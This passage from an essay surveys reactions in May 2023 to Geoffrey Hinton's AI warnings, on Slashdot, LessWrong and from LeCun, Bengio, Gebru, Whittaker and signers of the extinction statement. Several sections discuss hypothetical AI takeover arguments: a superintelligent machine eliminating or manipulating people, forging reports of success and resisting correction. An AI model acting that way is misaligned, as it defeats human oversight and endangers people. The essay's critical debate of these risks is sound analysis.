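Hinton has not become less worried. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he repeated that AI smarter than people might not need them and "may just take over", and he expected the influx of money and talent to bring such AI sooner. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, and reports that apparent setbacks had not changed their minds. These are the opinions of worried experts, however, and have the same limits as the list on Hacker News.

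Later events gave some support to the fear about competition. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he and other executives urged a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) found references to AI safety notably absent from his testimony, though he had mentioned it dozens of times in 2023, and noted that half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024. This doesn't prove that OpenAI would leave a dangerous system running, but it does show how much a company's public support for restraint can shrink in two years of competition.

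## Reactions elsewhere in May 2023

Elsewhere, people mostly argued about other parts of Hinton's warning. Commenters on another site for technical readers worried about what people would do with AI, users of the AI safety forum LessWrong discussed how to work with Hinton, and researchers disagreed about which dangers deserved attention first. They all chose to post, speak to a reporter or sign a statement, so their reactions are evidence of which arguments were circulating, not of what the public thought.

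### Slashdot

Slashdot's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'Godfather of AI', Leaves Google*, a discussion of the Times article, drew 123 comments. An early commenter asked what dangers people could imagine, and most of the answers concerned human misuse. One person wrote that AI could "DDOS truth itself", meaning that fakes could swamp the truth as attackers swamp a website with traffic. Another expected people to lose the skill to repair things, or even to ask the right questions about them, once chatbots ran technical support. A third feared managers more than machines, because managers would try to save money by letting a language model make decisions instead of giving advice, and it might cut off the water to a residential area.

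These commenters assumed that the technology would spread and that companies would not restrain themselves. One sceptic asked how a program that only writes text could do serious harm. Someone replied with the example of AutoGPT, which connected a chatbot to other programs, and imagined a user telling it to hack into North Korea's nuclear weapons. They argued that such a program could make far more attempts than a person, would not understand any reason to stop, and would give the ability to people who had never had it. Another user remarked that whenever people say they will be safe as long as nobody does X, "the code to do X is normally already available on GitHub", a site where programmers share their work.

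The bluntest dissenter wrote that people can commit atrocities with their bare hands, and that power-hungry leaders had held nuclear weapons for decades without ending the world. One reply was that technology lowers the risk to the attacker, since flying a drone into enemy territory is much safer than flying a bomber there. Another was that if one of the many close calls had ended in nuclear war, nobody would be left to discuss it. This makes survival weaker evidence, but still some evidence, because a limited nuclear war would have left plenty of people to record it.

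A comment with the top score also disputed Hinton's title, saying that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were the fathers of AI and that Hinton was the visionary behind neural networks only. This is fair, but it is a complaint about headlines and does not weaken his authority on neural networks. A former student from his 2005 class recalled asking whether his techniques were patented. Hinton said they were not and that anyone could use them. The student believed that Hinton had only wanted to understand the brain and was shocked by fake faces, fake news and military uses. That may explain some of his regret, but it omits that he sold a company to Google.

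Another comment with the top score made the subgoal argument without Hinton's comparison to biology, and listed survival and removing opponents as useful subgoals. The commenter concluded that a machine much smarter than people would "almost certainly" eliminate them. This goes too far, because removing opponents is useful only when it serves the machine's goals better than leaving them alone or working with them. The commenter later allowed that a machine too advanced for people to threaten might not bother to eliminate them, in which case a slightly less intelligent one would be more dangerous.

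When someone objected that AI would need people to maintain its computers and power supply, the commenter replied that it would manipulate them into doing so, an answer nobody had given in the Hacker News exchange. Another person asked why the machine would not tamper with its own sensors and give itself a perfect score instead of conquering anything. The commenter replied that changing its goal would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Who is right depends on the goal. A machine built to cure a disease gains nothing from a false report of a cure, but a machine built to obtain good reports might well forge one. Even then, it would have a reason to stop people from correcting the forgery.

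### LessWrong and Sotala's collection

Users of LessWrong had for years been discussing how AI might escape human control, and few disputed that Hinton was right to worry. One commenter wanted people working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to contact him and "coordinate messaging". The commenter thought Hinton had suddenly become the most credible public voice on the subject, but was unsure who should approach him. Somebody had evidently made an offer in a reply on Twitter, though the commenter did not know whether Hinton had seen it. The commenter did not mention that an agreed script would have made Hinton sound like a spokesman, when he was persuasive partly because he had reached his view on his own.

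Some users criticized Hinton. One wrote that he was among the few people who could not claim that somebody else would have done his work, and others brought up his radiology forecast and his 2015 remarks. Another was a little sad to hear that he planned to spend his retirement watching Netflix, seeing his children and studying a new learning algorithm. When someone replied that a man of 75 owed nobody any further effort, this user agreed that Hinton had no obligation, but had hoped for more from one of the people who had brought the field to this point.

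On 4 May Sotala posted his collection of Hinton's statements, because some people suspected that the Times had distorted Hinton's views to suit an anti-technology agenda. It puts passages from the Times and MIT Technology Review alongside Hinton's tweets and television interviews, including the one with CBS in March. Asked where people were making such claims, a participant could cite only a Reddit discussion that could no longer be found and at least one Facebook friend. The doubt may therefore have been rare, but the collection is good evidence against it, because Hinton had said much the same thing on camera to several broadcasters, once while he still worked for Google.

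Suspicion of the press had some basis. Hinton later called a headline from the Canadian broadcaster CBC "dishonest" because it put a journalist's remark that there was money to be made directly after his warning that AI could wipe out humans.

In his tweets, Hinton replied to other experts who challenged him. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, wrote that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton replied that most people had once thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop a much smarter machine from manipulating people into giving it control. The flat-earth comparison shows only that majorities can be wrong, which is also true of worried minorities. The question was better, since answering it required a reason instead of a head count. When Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, suggested asking cognitive scientists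 about human intelligence, he answered, "I am a cognitive scientist." He was less sure about dates, and admitted that he might be "totally wrong" about digital intelligence overtaking people.

### LeCun and Bengio

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejected Hinton's warning, while Bengio largely accepted it. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that LeCun expected intelligent machines to bring a "new renaissance for humanity" and disagreed that they would dominate people. On Twitter he had called it preposterous to think that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over. "They would have to be specifically designed to do so," he wrote, adding that people would obviously design them not to.

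LeCun was right that nothing about intelligence makes a takeover inevitable, and Hinton had said that all might be well if people could give machines the right goals. But LeCun assumed that designers would get the behaviour they intended. The subgoal argument is about machines that seek control although nobody designed them to, so LeCun did not answer it by repeating that nobody would design such machines. Hinton attributed their disagreement to different views on whether ChatGPT understands what it says. That explanation seems incomplete, because two people could agree on that and still disagree about whether engineers can control a much more capable system. LeCun still held his position in mid-June, when Taylor (2023) reported his view that AI would neither take over the world nor destroy humanity.

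Bengio told the Associated Press on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that saying "We're doomed" would not help. He attributed their main difference to temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more optimistic. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, adds that Bengio was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant. Bengio's chief worry at that point was that people might misuse chatbots that pass for human to spread disinformation, mount cyberattacks and destabilise democracies.

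They also differed over the pause letter, which Bengio had signed and Hinton thought unrealistic. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes Bengio explaining in early April that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year before. So Bengio, like Hinton, had changed his mind recently because of the same systems. His public statements became more pessimistic during May. By 18 May, Fortune (2023) reports, he was warning that people risked losing control of more advanced AI within the decade. At the end of the month he said, "You could say I feel lost," according to Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*.

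### Timnit Gebru and the harms of existing AI

Other researchers objected that Hinton was drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Similar concerns had come up at Google in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. They argued that models trained on text from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where most contributors are men, learn and reproduce the prejudices in that text.

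Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including being told who had reviewed it, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She then emailed female colleagues, accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices, and learned the next day that her job was over. Google maintained that she had resigned, as Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts.

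Margaret Mitchell, who had also led Google's AI ethics team and lost her job soon after Gebru, told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. She said he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women "to worry about something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, who had organised Google staff against a military contract and left in 2019, called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said she had never seen him at a rally or heard him support colleagues whom Google was punishing.

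CNN raised Gebru's case with Hinton on 2 May. He answered that her group's concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over, and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. A LessWrong reader suspected that someone had trimmed the quotation to make him sound dismissive, but checked it and found it complete. That summer Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had stayed silent about her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his ranking of the dangers but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

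His explanation reasonably excuses him from taking sides over how she left, but it does not explain why he said nothing about her paper, whose claims he could have judged for himself. Whittaker also had a good answer to his remark about leaving first. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who stay quiet when a company retaliates help make it unsafe. A researcher who followed his advice would also give up any influence over the company's products.

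The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. Hinton used "existential" for a threat to the whole species. Whittaker replied that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. That is true, in a different sense of the word, of someone who loses a livelihood or goes to prison because of a faulty program. Extinction would be worse than discrimination, but which deserves more effort now also depends on how likely extinction is and whether anyone can do much about it yet, and Hinton offered no probability.

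Whittaker's case against the longer-term danger was weaker. She saw no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness", but a machine need not be conscious to pursue a subgoal. She also argued that people can still unplug the servers, which is the off-switch objection from Hacker News, and the same replies apply. Finally, she suggested that Hinton feared superintelligent AI because it would take power from men like him, but she offered no evidence that this was his motive.

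Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer, agreed that talk of extinction got in the way of practical policy and said it relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". He ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. If money had shaped Hinton's statements, they would probably have been closer to Gomez's.

Hinton had also told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). A commentary in West Hawaii Today (2023) objected that a real whistle-blower would reveal what was happening inside Google, as Gebru had tried to do. The objection is sound, because Hinton gave a warning without exposing wrongdoing. He disclosed nothing confidential and praised the company.

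Hacker News users argued about Gebru's paper again in June 2026, in a thread titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*. One user, timmg, asked whether a model's social biases were any different from knowledge. Another, tptacek, replied that it would be extremely bad if patterns in the training data led a lending system to offer women worse terms. tptacek defended Gebru's concern without comparing it to the risk of extinction.

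### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Hinton signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times' *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories from the field and noted that LeCun was not among them. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that no leaders from Meta, his employer, had signed. It lists Hinton, Hassabis and Stuart Russell, three of the four men on the Hacker News list of worried experts, as notable signatories.

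Hinton could sign the Center for AI Safety's statement after declining to support the pause letter because the statement names a priority and proposes no policy. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. Hinton has since gone further by signing a later appeal that asks developers not to build superintelligence for now. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* lists him and Bengio as the first two names on the appeal.

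Brevity also made the signatures harder to interpret. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and then explained that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and thought AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons as something to take seriously without panic. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He agreed with the researchers Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. The three concluded that more urgent risks, such as inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, should carry more weight. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, wrote "I Don't Get It!" in a response titled *Existential Risk?*, though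 he respected some of the signatories.

The statement reached the front page of Hacker News the same day. A supporter who read the thread early on reported that the most common objection, made in the top two comments at the time, was that the AI companies were attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established firms from competitors. The supporter also saw many people arguing against this and found some of the discussion surprisingly good. In a separate Hacker News thread from around that time, a user called rvz argued that OpenAI could not compete with free, open-source models, so it was using "doomsday tales" to frighten governments into imposing licences that would wipe those models out.

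This objection was about who would profit from the warning, whereas the mid-May exchange on Hacker News had been about whether people could stop a dangerous machine. The objection had some basis, because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two weeks earlier. It fits the executives much better than Hinton, who had left Google, or the many professors who signed. LeCun later tried to extend it to both groups. In a message quoted in *Regulate Us!*, a discussion on the Scanalyst forum, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. On that account, Hinton could be sincere and still help the companies. That is a reason to examine any proposed licence closely, but it has no bearing on whether machines would seek control.
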